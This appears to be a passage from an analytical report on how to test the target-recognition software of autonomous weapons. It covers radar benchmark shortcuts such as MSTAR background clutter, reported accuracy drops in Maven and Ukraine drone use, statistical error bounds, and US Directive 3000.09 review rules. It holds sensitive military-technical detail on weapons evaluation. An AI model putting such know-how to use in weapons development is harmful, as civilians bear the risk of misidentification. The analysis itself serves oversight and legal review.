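A contract could support the rule that the munition breaks off its attack when a protected vehicle comes within 50 metres of the target. Suppose testers find that, in clear weather, the munition's estimate of the distance between two vehicles is never wrong by more than 5 metres. If the software breaks off at an estimated 55 metres, engineers can prove that it always does so before the true distance falls below 50, provided the error stays within that limit and the recogniser has detected the protected vehicle.

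A limit on wrong labels is harder to use. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes that a system work out which situations are consistent with what it observes and act as if the riskiest one were true. If the recogniser might ever label an ambulance "tank", any vehicle labelled "tank" could be an ambulance, and a munition that followed this rule would never attack. The contract could instead allow the error in at most 0.05 per cent of encounters with ambulances. Engineers could use that figure to calculate the risk from the whole weapon, but testers would still have to support it with flight trials.

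## The MSTAR radar benchmark: what a high test score shows

Before flight trials, developers usually test a recogniser on stored images. The standard collection of radar images of military vehicles is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which DARPA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory released in the late 1990s. Networks now label about 99 per cent of its standard test images correctly. But a network trained on the same images with the vehicles blacked out still names the missing vehicle about 73 per cent of the time, so a high score is weak evidence that a network has learned to recognise vehicles.

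### The collection and its tests

Sandia National Laboratories collected the images with synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from many points along an aircraft's path into one detailed picture. The radar works at night and in any weather. The MSTAR images show details as small as about 30 centimetres across. Each image has one parked vehicle in the centre, with a dark radar shadow behind it and grass around it. Radar engineers call the echoes from the surroundings clutter.

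The ten classes are two tanks (T-62 and T-72), four armoured carriers and scout vehicles (BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70), a self-propelled gun (2S1), an anti-aircraft gun (ZSU-23-4), a lorry (ZIL-131) and a bulldozer (D7).

In the standard test, developers train on images taken with the radar looking down at 17 degrees and test on images taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, counts 3,671 training images and 3,203 test images. Tests under extended operating conditions involve larger changes, such as a steeper angle, a different version of the vehicle, added noise or an object hiding part of the target.

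*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared eight networks, which scored between 93 and 98 per cent on the standard test. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that many methods have also reached peak performance on popular extended tests that change the angle or the vehicle's version. Noise and small training sets still cause difficulty. The public images taken at steeper angles cover only some of the classes, which limits the tests researchers can build from them.

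Keydel, Lee and Moore (1996) explain in *MSTAR extended operating conditions* that the original programme aimed to predict a vehicle's radar image from physical models, because methods that match measured examples work only in the conditions those examples cover. Ross and Mossing (1999) write in *MSTAR evaluation* that the programme's evaluators had also gained "a more mature understanding of the critical aspects of independence in evaluation" by then. Most later researchers instead trained networks on the measured examples and used the standard test as their main measure of performance.

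### Naming a vehicle that is not in the picture

Shaya set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-by-128 image to zero, leaving only a frame of grass 16 pixels wide. The black square was the same size in every image, so it could not reveal the vehicle's size. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. A much smaller network was correct 62 per cent of the time.

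Some radar echoes bounce between a vehicle and the ground, so the clutter near the vehicle could contain traces of it. Widening the black square from 64 to 96 pixels should have hidden more of these traces, but it reduced accuracy by less than two points. This suggests that the main clue is spread through the grass rather than concentrated near the vehicle.

Researchers had known of the problem for two decades. Shaya credits Schumacher and colleagues with showing in 2004 and 2005 that several methods scored well by using background clutter that was identical in the training and test images. In *SAR ATR of Ground Vehicles Based on LM-BN-CNN* (2018), Zhou, Wang and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it was right more than 40 per cent of the time.

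The likely reason is that each type of vehicle stood in only one or a few places. Liu and colleagues report that the collection includes three grasslands but most of the public images come from one location. Even within one field, the height, density and wetness of the grass affect how it reflects radar. If the T-72 stood on one patch and the BTR-70 on another, a classifier could tell them apart by the grass. This explanation is an inference from the images, because the collection details that could confirm it are not public.

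### How much an ordinary network relies on the grass

Shaya's frames show that the grass contains enough information to identify most of the vehicles. But a network trained on whole images might not use the grass, because the vehicle alone would have been enough. A network given only the central square scored 98.5 per cent.

In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained a network on whole images and then blacked out parts of the test images. Hiding the vehicle cut accuracy from 98 to 27 per cent, and hiding the background clutter cut it to 33 per cent. The black areas themselves may have caused part of each fall, because the network had never seen them in training.

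The network recognised the BTR-70 in 70 per cent of images that showed only its surroundings, but in only 6 per cent of those that showed only the vehicle. It identified the ZIL-131 lorry in 97 per cent of images that showed only the surroundings. The ZIL-131 result is less reliable evidence because, as Belloni and colleagues point out, the network may output "ZIL" whenever it is uncertain.

Li and colleagues measured each region's contribution with the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among players. Suppose a network's score for the correct class is 0 with a blank image, 4 with only the vehicle visible, 2 with only the grass and 10 with both. The grass adds 2 if it appears first and 6 if it appears after the vehicle. Its Shapley value is the average, 4, or 40 per cent of the total. Li and colleagues did the same with three regions (vehicle, shadow and clutter),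 averaging over all six orders in which the regions can appear.

Clutter, such as grass, accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total in the eight networks. A buyer who chose by test accuracy would have picked the network that relied most on clutter. That network scored 98.2 per cent on the test, but clutter made up 50 per cent of its total and the vehicle only 27 per cent.

Li and colleagues also tested one possible cause of the networks' reliance on background clutter. In MSTAR, the brightness of a vehicle relative to its background differs between classes, and these differences are much the same in the training and test sets. When the researchers randomly varied the brightness of the clutter to remove this clue, the networks relied on clutter less. The larger networks still used its texture, however, so correcting the brightness bias did not end their reliance on clutter.

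### Why a random split cannot expose the fault

Suppose someone collects 1,000 radar images in which every tank stands on wet grass and every lorry on dry grass. A developer picks 700 at random for training and tests on the other 300. A recogniser that uses only the grass to tell them apart gets all 300 right. Testing it on another 100,000 images with the same pairing of vehicle and grass would produce the same perfect score with narrower confidence bounds. Only images of tanks on dry grass or lorries on wet grass would reveal the error, and the collection has none.

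MSTAR's standard split separates training and test images by angle, but the angles differ by only two degrees and each vehicle sits on the same ground in both sets. A random split puts near-copies of training images in the test set, because images of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly identical.

Collecting images in more places does not stop a network from relying on the background if images from the same place appear in both the training and test sets. ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues at China's National University of Defense Technology built to replace MSTAR, covers 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil. They report 194,324 images, but Shaya points out that this counts each image twice, in two coordinate systems, and uses 97,375. When Shaya split the images at random, a network given only the background identified the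 vehicle type 63.3 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. To check whether the mask hiding the vehicle revealed its type, Shaya trained another network on the mask's position alone, and it scored 5.2 per cent.

### Matched and changed conditions

Liu and colleagues compared ten classification methods on a random split and on splits that changed one condition between training and testing. The table gives the best accuracy any method reached on each split.

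| Change between training and test | Training images | Best accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| None (random split) | 68,091 | 96.4% |
| Different radar frequency band | 27,711 | 89.2% |
| Different polarisation (orientation of the radar waves) | 24,361 | 84.6% |
| Radar looks down at 30, 45 or 60 degrees instead of 15 | 24,361 | 43.1% |
| City, factory and woodland instead of sandstone and bare soil | 19,584 | 33.6% |
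| Vehicle seen from directions absent from training | 18,636 | 29.0% |

The smaller training sets do not explain the largest falls in score. The tests for polarisation and look-down angle used the same number of training images, but the best result was 84.6 per cent for polarisation and 43.1 per cent for look-down angle. In Shaya's version of the scene test, a network trained on the two simple scenes scored 96.8 per cent on other images of those scenes and 22.8 per cent on images of the new scenes.

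Scores on the random split were also a poor guide to which method would do best in new scenes. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 unlabelled radar images, came first on the random split with 96.4 per cent but scored 19.5 per cent in new scenes. HDANet, the best method in new scenes, scored 89.1 per cent on the random split. HDANet is also trained to mark out the vehicle's area in the image, which may have made it rely less on the background.

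Background clues account for only a small part of the fall in accuracy in new scenes. When Shaya blacked out everything except a square around the vehicle, accuracy in new scenes rose from 22.8 to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been misleading the network. But the same network scored 94.7 per cent on images from its training scenes masked in the same way, so a gap of 64 points remained. Some of that gap may arise because buildings hide part of a vehicle from the radar or because echoes from trees overlap with the vehicle's own. Some may also come from the ground still visible inside the square. Removing every background clue from the munition's training data would therefore fix only part of the problem.

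Training on more radar images did not remove the shortcut either. With the vehicles blacked out, SARATR-X, which was first trained on radar images, was 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate than a network first trained on ordinary photographs, so it had learned to get more information from the background. Shaya tested only one such model and one way of training it.

### Tests that can expose it

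The direct remedy is to test at sites that are not in the training data. *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR* explains that researchers at Cranfield University did this on a small scale, with models of three armoured vehicles, after noticing that some methods did well on MSTAR even with the targets hidden. They used different laboratory backgrounds for training and testing, and turned the turrets to different angles. The network that Belloni and colleagues trained on shifted copies of the images with added noise scored 92 per cent, and the one trained without them scored 79 per cent. On MSTAR the gap between two such networks was under three points, so the harder test showed more clearly which was better. But the test used three mostly plastic models in a laboratory, where conditions are very different from those on a farm road.

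Testers without a second site can cut the vehicles out of their test images and paste them onto other backgrounds. Shaya reports that Geng and colleagues found that accuracy on MSTAR fell to between 50 and 60 per cent when they swapped the backgrounds this way. The method is cheap, but some of the fall may come from the editing, because an edited image may lack the shadows and reflections that a real vehicle would produce in its new surroundings.

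Testers can also hold back some vehicles of a known type from training. A network might have learned to recognise a T-72 by the fuel drums on the one tank it saw in training, and testing it on a T-72 without drums would show this. Testing new vehicles on the same ground would not reveal whether the network relies on the grass, though, so testers need to change both the vehicles and the ground.

Testers also need objects that belong to no trained class. A plain classifier must assign every image to one of its classes, so it would label a bus as a military vehicle. A classifier with a rejection option can leave the bus unclassified. Ramamoorthy and Casasent (2004), in *Classification and rejection of MSTAR data*, trained such a classifier on eight of the MSTAR types and tested whether it rejected the other two, called "confusers". They also tested it on images with no vehicle. Patnaik and Casasent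 (2007), in *SAR classification and confuser and clutter rejection tests on MSTAR ten-class data*, ran similar tests with another method. The share of confusers that a classifier accepts corresponds to a false target rate. In MSTAR, however, a confuser may stand on a patch of grass that doesn't appear in the training images, and a classifier could reject it because of the grass rather than the vehicle.

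One of Shaya's experiments shows how badly a network without a rejection option can perform. The network was trained on images of all 40 vehicle types from 15 degrees, but only 30 of them from 60 degrees. When tested at 60 degrees on the other ten types, it identified 9 per cent of the images correctly and labelled 89.5 per cent as one of the 30 types. If it had been trained on no images from 60 degrees, it would have been right 22 per cent of the time. It had apparently learned to label any image from that angle as one of the 30 types. It identified 69 per cent of images of those 30 types correctly, so a user might have thought it competent at that angle.

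As a simple safeguard, Shaya suggests that the system pass an image to an analyst when the training images of a candidate type were taken at angles very different from the radar's current angle, which the system always knows. The munition has no analyst, but it could abstain. This check would not catch a vehicle type missing from the training data altogether.

### Which protected objects the collections contain

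| Collection | Military types | Civilian vehicles | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 10 | None | 14,557 images |
| SAMPLE | 10, some also in MSTAR | None | 2,690 public images, simulated and measured |
| Cranfield models | 3 | None | 1,728 images |
| US Air Force wide-angle data | None | 33 vehicles, many of the same model | Radar data that users turn into images |
| ATRNet-STAR | None | 40 types, including buses, vans and lorries | 97,375 images |

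Most of these collections were made for other purposes. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes matched images for studying the gap between simulated and real radar. In *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*, Dungan, Ash and colleagues describe the US Air Force data, which cover parked civilian vehicles and metal reflectors seen from every side. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR also show parked vehicles, so neither can test whether a system would spare a crew climbing out to surrender.

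MSTAR-style tests, which use only military vehicles, can show how often the munition's recogniser confuses a tank with the troop carrier that shares its hull with ambulances. They cannot show how often it would mistake something civilian for a target. A ten-class network with 99 per cent test accuracy and no option to reject an image would label every civilian car as one of its ten types. The law defines civilian objects as everything that is not a military objective, so rejecting unfamiliar objects is closer to the legal task of distinction than telling a T-62 from a T-72.

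Combining existing collections does not solve this. Liu and colleagues tested networks on MSTAR's ten vehicle types together with 40 of their own, and the best overall accuracy was 85.2 per cent. But every military image came from an American aircraft in the 1990s, and every civilian one came from a Chinese drone about 30 years later, with detail at least twice as fine. A network could therefore separate military from civilian vehicles perfectly by image sharpness. Even if it mistook no civilian vehicle for a military one, the test would show little about how it would classify a bus and a tank seen by the same radar.

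To train and test the munition's recogniser, the army would need to park its target types and its protected types in turn on the same spots, so that the recogniser could not use the ground to tell the classes apart. It could do this at ten sites, train the recogniser on seven and test it on the other three, reporting the false target rate for each protected class at each site. Three sites would still be a small sample of the places where the munition might fly, however many images the army took at each.

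## Military trials and field use when conditions change

Networks that did well on stored radar images lost most of their accuracy in new scenes, and reports from military trials and the war in Ukraine describe similar drops. These reports are weaker evidence than the benchmarks because most give a single percentage without stating how many images it covers or what counted as an error. None gives a false target rate for protected people or objects.

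### The Air Force missile recogniser

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to the Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. Testers then gave it data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate of its accuracy was 90 per cent.

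The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the programme can tell which change made the program perform worse. Simpson's figure could be the share of missiles the program found or the share of its detections that were correct. His spoken remarks are the only public source. In a 2026 Air Force Times article, Katie Livingstone says the result came from "real conditions", but the original account describes a test.

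Simpson blamed the training data. Better data would be hard to get because developers can photograph pedestrians from every angle but can rarely do the same with Russian or Chinese missiles.

### Project Maven in new places

The best-known figures on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, come from a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to The Kyiv Independent's summary of that report, soldiers correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven does so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. Livingstone attributes the figures to Pentagon data, but describes them as rates for objects in general, with the drop occurring in bad weather or poor visibility. Neither account includes how often the soldiers or the software mistook something else for a tank.

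The comparison with people is also uncertain. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book on Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to measure accuracy, partly because it had no baseline for human accuracy.

*Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that models with a success rate of 70 per cent in Afghanistan managed only 30 per cent in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty ground. Manson told The Wire China that in Ukraine in 2022 the algorithms could not recognise tanks or objects in snow, and that detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 per cent. The team collected new satellite images of Russian tanks and had its suppliers retrain the software, after which the scores began to recover. The low figures for Ukraine are therefore out of date, but she gives no figure for the recovery.

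Newer results are mixed. Manson says that Maven's software can now recognise a Chinese destroyer, but that it is still far less accurate at sea than anyone wants. In a podcast, *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), she said of attempts to put such software on American drones that automatic target recognition "has not been successful".

Two other figures are for false detections, which bear more directly on distinction. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that more than half of Maven's early detections in Somalia were wrong. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after it reached Ukraine. At that rate, one pass over the anti-armour munition's 40-square-kilometre box would produce about 400 incorrect detections. This is not an estimate of false attacks, because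 Maven looks for many kinds of object and passes its detections to people.

Software can also detect civilians whom people miss. The same review describes an American analyst who took 40 seconds to spot a shepherd walking into view just before a drone strike. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is one video, chosen after the event, but it shows why a trial should give people and software the same images.

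A recognition system can't correct an outdated target file. On 28 February 2026 an American missile hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 168 people, according to Livingstone. The school was once inside the perimeter of a neighbouring naval base. Former military officials blamed outdated data maintained by people, though the Pentagon had not given an official explanation when Livingstone wrote. A recognition system that correctly found the building at those coordinates would have confirmed it as the target.

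### People the detector had not learned to see

Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) describes an exercise reported in Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. DARPA had spent six days training a robot's detector with a team of Marines. Eight of the Marines then tried to reach the robot unnoticed, using unusual movement and improvised cover, and it detected none of them. Scharre explains that the detector had learned to recognise people walking.

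If the eight attempts were independent, they would show with 95 per cent confidence that the detector missed at least 69 per cent of such approaches. But some of the Marines worked in pairs, so the evidence is weaker. DARPA replied that this appeared to be an early prototype test and that its next experiment went better than expected in a much harder environment, but it gave no figures.

The exercise involved evasion, but the same weakness could affect people who are not trying to hide. The munition's software could miss a wounded civilian who is crawling, or two medics carrying a stretcher, because they do not look like people walking. The munition's rule to break off when a person comes within 50 metres would not protect anyone the software failed to detect.

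### Hit rates in Ukraine

The largest reported improvements come from terminal guidance, software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight after an operator has picked the target. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study by the Washington research institute CSIS based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of strikes from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade, whose rate rose from 20 to 80 per cent with a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. Dozens of units now use the company's drone, which takes over for the last 500 metres, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine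 war* (2026).

A hit rate measures how often drones reach the targets operators chose, not whether those choices were lawful. If operators chose 100 vehicles and 5 were civilian lorries, a hit rate of 15 per cent would mean hitting, on average, about 14 military vehicles and 0.75 civilian ones. At 75 per cent, the drones would hit about 71 military vehicles and 3.75 civilian ones. Civilian vehicles make up 5 per cent of the hits in both cases, because the guidance is equally likely to hit either kind of vehicle once an operator has chosen it.

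By 2026 some drones could also select their own targets. In The War Zone's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of the Azov corps says that the software on its drones, which include the American-made Hornet, can recognise a type of vehicle and attack it without an operator. The corps's policy is that an operator decides. NV's *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (2026) describes a crew from another unit that confirms each target and places a cursor on it before the software takes over. Neither article gives the number of wrongly identified vehicles. Azov also says, according to UNITED24 Media, that high-resolution video lets its operators tell military from civilian traffic, but this claim is about the operators' ability, not the software's.

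Accounts of the recognition software conflict. CSIS reports that it can lock on to targets about a kilometre away in combat and can counter camouflage and decoys. Ihor Matviyuk, whose company builds semi-autonomous drones, told Livingstone that automatic targeting catches less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. His estimate is informal, but it is more credible because he has a commercial reason to make the technology sound better.

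Russian crews have also painted lorries with black and white stripes, apparently to confuse the software. The Hornet crew told NV they welcome the stripes, but nobody has published recognition rates for striped and plain lorries.

A hit rate is a poor measure of whether a system can tell lawful targets from protected people and objects, as a strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 shows. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), relaying The New York Times, reports that a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station and killed three people. Katola's *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026) says investigators found a small AI computer with readable object-recognition code in the wreckage. But Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) says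 operators had chosen the petrol station as the target area and the software picked only the final aim point. The software may have worked as its makers intended, and a hit rate could count the strike as a success.

The table grades these reports by how much they reveal about a system's ability to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects.

| Evidence | Reported figure | Basis | Value as evidence of discrimination |
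|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force recogniser | About 25% right, 90% confident | One general's remarks | Low: the kind of error is unclear |
| Maven identifying tanks | About 60%, or 30% in snow; soldiers 84% | Pentagon data relayed by the press | Low: false targets are missing |
| Maven in Ukraine | Ten false detections per square kilometre | A journalist's research | Moderate: false detections, but of unspecified objects |
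| Marines exercise | Eight of eight people undetected | A book's account; DARPA confirms only a similar test | Moderate for missed people, none for false targets |
| Guided drones in Ukraine | Success up from 10–20% to 70–80% | Interviews with officials and makers | None |

### What a small shift can do to a tested error rate

Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, call distribution shift "data drift". Their broader term, "model drift", also covers changes in the correct classification of what an image shows, such as when an army adopts new uniforms. The harm from either can be limited mathematically if each encounter is defined to include both the image and the true status of what it shows.

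The total variation distance, d, between two mixes of encounters is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of encounters. One such set contains every encounter in which the munition would label a protected vehicle a target. The probability of that set is the false target rate, so it can differ between the test and the real operation by at most d:

error in use ≤ error in testing + d

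If the true rate in the test mix is 0.1 per cent and d is 5 per cent, the formula guarantees only that the rate in use is at most 5.1 per cent. Over 500 encounters with protected vehicles, the expected number of false targets could be as high as 25.5, compared with 0.5 at the test rate.

As a worst case, suppose 5 per cent of the protected vehicles in a district are a kind of harvester that never appeared in the test, and the munition labels every one a target. The other 95 per cent are the usual mix, of which it mislabels 0.1 per cent. The overall error rate is then 0.95 × 0.1 + 5, or about 5.1 per cent. If the munition handled the harvesters correctly, the rate would be slightly below 0.1 per cent, although d would be the same. A million more flights past the usual vehicles would not change the 5 percentage points that the harvesters add.

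The same inequality also gives the minimum difference between two mixes that could explain a change in success rate. If Maven's success rate fell from 70 to 30 per cent with the same software and the same definition of success, the mixes in Afghanistan and the Philippines differed by at least 40 per cent.

Measuring d in advance is harder. An engineer can train a second network to classify images as coming from the test range or the district. Given equal numbers of each, the best possible classifier is correct (1 + d) ÷ 2 of the time, so if the network is correct 60 per cent of the time, d is at least 20 per cent. But if the network does no better than chance, d could still be large, because a better network might succeed. In practice, differences in soil or light would probably reveal where most images came from, pushing d towards 100 per cent and making the bound useless as a pass condition.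 Engineers need judgement and tests in the new conditions to find out which differences affect the recogniser.

### What an average can hide

A subgroup's error rate can be as high as the average error rate divided by the subgroup's share of the test. If a munition mislabels 0.1 per cent of all test encounters, it could mislabel 10 per cent of a subgroup that makes up 1 per cent of those encounters, and every member of a subgroup that makes up 0.1 per cent.

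Suppose armoured ambulances covered with snow are 1 in 10,000 of the protected vehicles in a mixed test, and the munition labels them all as tanks. A 2,995-trial test has a 74 per cent chance of including none. If an evacuation then makes them 5 per cent of the protected vehicles, the munition will wrongly select about one protected vehicle in 20. Reporting a separate rate for ambulances in snow would expose the fault, but testers can report rates only for subgroups they have thought of.

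In *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2021) trained a network to identify the use of buildings and land in satellite images, then tested it on images from later years. It was right 53 per cent of the time overall but only 32 per cent in Africa, its worst region. Many of the images came from other regions, so the overall figure did not reflect how poorly the network performed in Africa.

### Calibration

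Engineers usually calibrate a trained network by temperature scaling. They divide its raw scores by one number, the temperature, which they choose so that the network's confidence matches its success rate on a set of held-out images. This match holds, within sampling error, for new images from the same mix.

The Air Force program shows how large the gap can become when the mix changes. Having the system abstain whenever its confidence was below 80 per cent would probably have prevented few of its errors. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues, 2019) reports a wider experiment, which tested several methods on images with increasing blur, noise and other distortions. Methods that were well calibrated on clean images were not reliably so on distorted ones. Calibration got worse for every method as the distortion grew, including the one that worked best, which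 averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks.

Temperature scaling can't improve discrimination, even when the mix of vehicles stays the same. It divides the raw scores by one number, so if a recogniser chooses only between "target" and "protected", the vehicles stay in the same order and a tractor that scored above a tank still scores above it.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

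A detector for unfamiliar inputs scores each image by how much it differs from the training data, and the munition does not attack if the score is above a cut-off. Engineers can set the cut-off so that the detector rejects, say, 5 per cent of familiar vehicles, but they can guarantee that rate only while the mix of familiar vehicles stays the same. They cannot state what share of unfamiliar inputs the detector will catch, because they have no sample that covers everything unfamiliar.

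Methods for detecting unfamiliar images can perform surprisingly badly. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained models to estimate how probable an image was. Models trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher probabilities to pictures of house numbers, which they had never seen, than to photographs of animals and vehicles. Later detectors do better on many such comparisons, but a snow-covered ambulance that looks like a tank is harder to flag as unfamiliar than a house number, because it resembles the training images of tanks.

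Abstaining also makes the munition less effective. If the detector rejects 5 per cent of real targets at random, a detection rate of 95 per cent drops to about 90, below the munition's requirement. An opponent could increase the loss by painting stripes on its lorries. They would still be lawful targets, but a munition that abstains when a target looks unfamiliar would not attack them. A detector that examines only the patches passed on by the first detection step would never have examined the Marines.

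### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from past examples without assuming anything about how the network works. For the munition, engineers could fly past 999 tractors, record the highest "target" score in each pass, and set the attack threshold at the highest of the 999 scores. If the next tractor comes from the same mix, its score is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000, the false target limit.

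This method uses about a third of the 2,995 trials calculated earlier, but its guarantee is weaker. The 1 in 1,000 rate is an average over all the sets of 999 tractors engineers might have drawn. For the one threshold they set, the chance that the true rate exceeds 1 in 1,000 can be as high as 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent again takes 2,995 tractors. The threshold may also be so high that the munition misses most tanks.

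The key assumption is that new encounters are exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. A move to another district breaks this assumption, and in the worst case the error rate again rises by the full distance d. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured a milder case in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They predicted aircraft wing noise using intervals meant to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. After they changed the mix of test conditions, the intervals contained it about 82 per cent of the time.

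Giving more weight to past examples that were common in the new mix restored the rate to about 90 per cent. Engineers could do the same for harvest time if they knew how much more common each kind of tractor would be, but they could not reweight a harvester that was missing from their examples. Other versions of the method adjust the threshold as they go, but they require the right answer after each prediction, and a munition gets no such feedback before its only dive.

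### Runtime monitors

A runtime monitor can enforce the munition's box and time limit, and it can also check the conditions the recogniser is working in. The Air Force program's sensor presumably had a known viewing angle, so a few lines of code could have flagged the move from oblique to near-vertical images. Engineers can prove that such code works, but they still have to assume that the listed limits cover the conditions that cause errors. A limit on viewing angle, for example, would not have flagged the snow in Ukraine.

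A monitor can also check for changes in the overall mix of images. Suppose the detector for unfamiliar inputs normally flags 5 per cent of vehicles, but 10 per cent in an unusual district, and that each of the ten munitions scans 50 vehicles. An alarm set to sound at six flags per munition would go off in about 4 per cent of normal flights and miss about 62 per cent of flights over unusual districts. Pooling the flags from all 500 vehicles would catch about 99 per cent of unusual districts with a similar rate of false alarms, if the flags were independent. But the pooled count would be complete only after the munitions had finished their flights, so the commander would do better to send a reconnaissance drone with the same camera and software first.

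In Ukraine, the operator usually monitors the targeting system. This safeguard depends on the operator having time to look. Kraus quotes an American officer's description of approving Maven's conclusions one after another: "Accept. Accept. Accept." The safeguard also depends on a radio link. According to Salon, versions of the Russian V2U drone recovered in late 2025 no longer contained the communications equipment that would suggest operator control.

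### Large pretrained vision models

Models trained on hundreds of millions of images from the internet cope with many changes much better than older networks. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced one such model, called CLIP. CLIP and an ordinary network each labelled 76 per cent of a standard set of photographs correctly, but on sketches of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 60 per cent and the ordinary network 25 per cent.

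One explanation is that the internet contains plenty of sketches. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by training CLIP models only on natural photographs. They found that a significant part of CLIP's performance had come from training on examples of the tested styles. For the munition, it therefore matters whether the pretraining images included enough infrared views of armoured ambulances, tractors and tanks in the relevant season. Few such images are public. Even SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, did badly in new scenes.

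Small drones often can't run a large model. CSIS reports that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets that can run on cheap chips, and retrain them as the battlefield changes. Retraining can restore some accuracy, though it took time for Maven. After each retraining, the model's false target rate has to be tested again.

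## United States Directive 3000.09 and the legal review of weapons

Engineers can retrain a recogniser in days, but testing it again can take months. Military rules therefore must specify how much evidence a weapon needs before soldiers use it, and which changes make earlier evidence out of date. The American rules are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons. The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" in a weapon, but it sets no error rate, confidence level or number of trials. Senior officials must also approve some weapons before the armed forces develop or use them.

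### Which weapons need senior approval

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but a model of tank does not. The hypothetical anti-armour munition is therefore autonomous, even though an officer chose the vehicle types, the place and the time.

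The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to approve the munition before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for research would also have to approve it before formal development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from senior review, but not from its testing rules. The main exemption covers weapons that defend bases, ships or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they attack objects rather than people and an operator can stop them. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify, although a battery in that mode fired the missiles that killed Lieutenant White in 2003.

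The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but not the testing rules or the legal reviews that each service must carry out. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress requires the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days and, through 2029, to report annually on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. The defence authorisation act for 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of every waiver, in the section that AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* reproduces. The notice need not include how often the weapon mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one.

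### The evidence each demand calls for

The table applies the directive's main requirements to the munition. The middle column gives one interpretation of what a careful tester would accept, and the last column gives the standard in the text.

| Demand | Evidence that would satisfy it | Standard in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the weapon works as expected | A limit, a confidence level and a count of independent trials for each protected class and condition | "Sufficient" |
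| Realistic environments | Flights at sites absent from the training data, among ordinary traffic | "Realistic" |
| Adaptive adversaries | Flights against a team that has studied the recogniser and may use nets, paint and decoys | "Realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits of time and area | Tests or a proof that the software never permits a dive outside the box or after 30 minutes | Whatever the commander intends |
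| Stopping, or asking an operator, when the weapon cannot keep to those limits | Staged aborts | None |
| Few failures, with limited consequences | False target rate and detection rate at the same threshold | "Acceptable levels" |
| Quick correction of faults | A timed exercise in which engineers retrain, retest and reload the recogniser | "Sufficient rapidity" |
| Retesting after changes | A new count of trials on the changed model | "Appropriate" |
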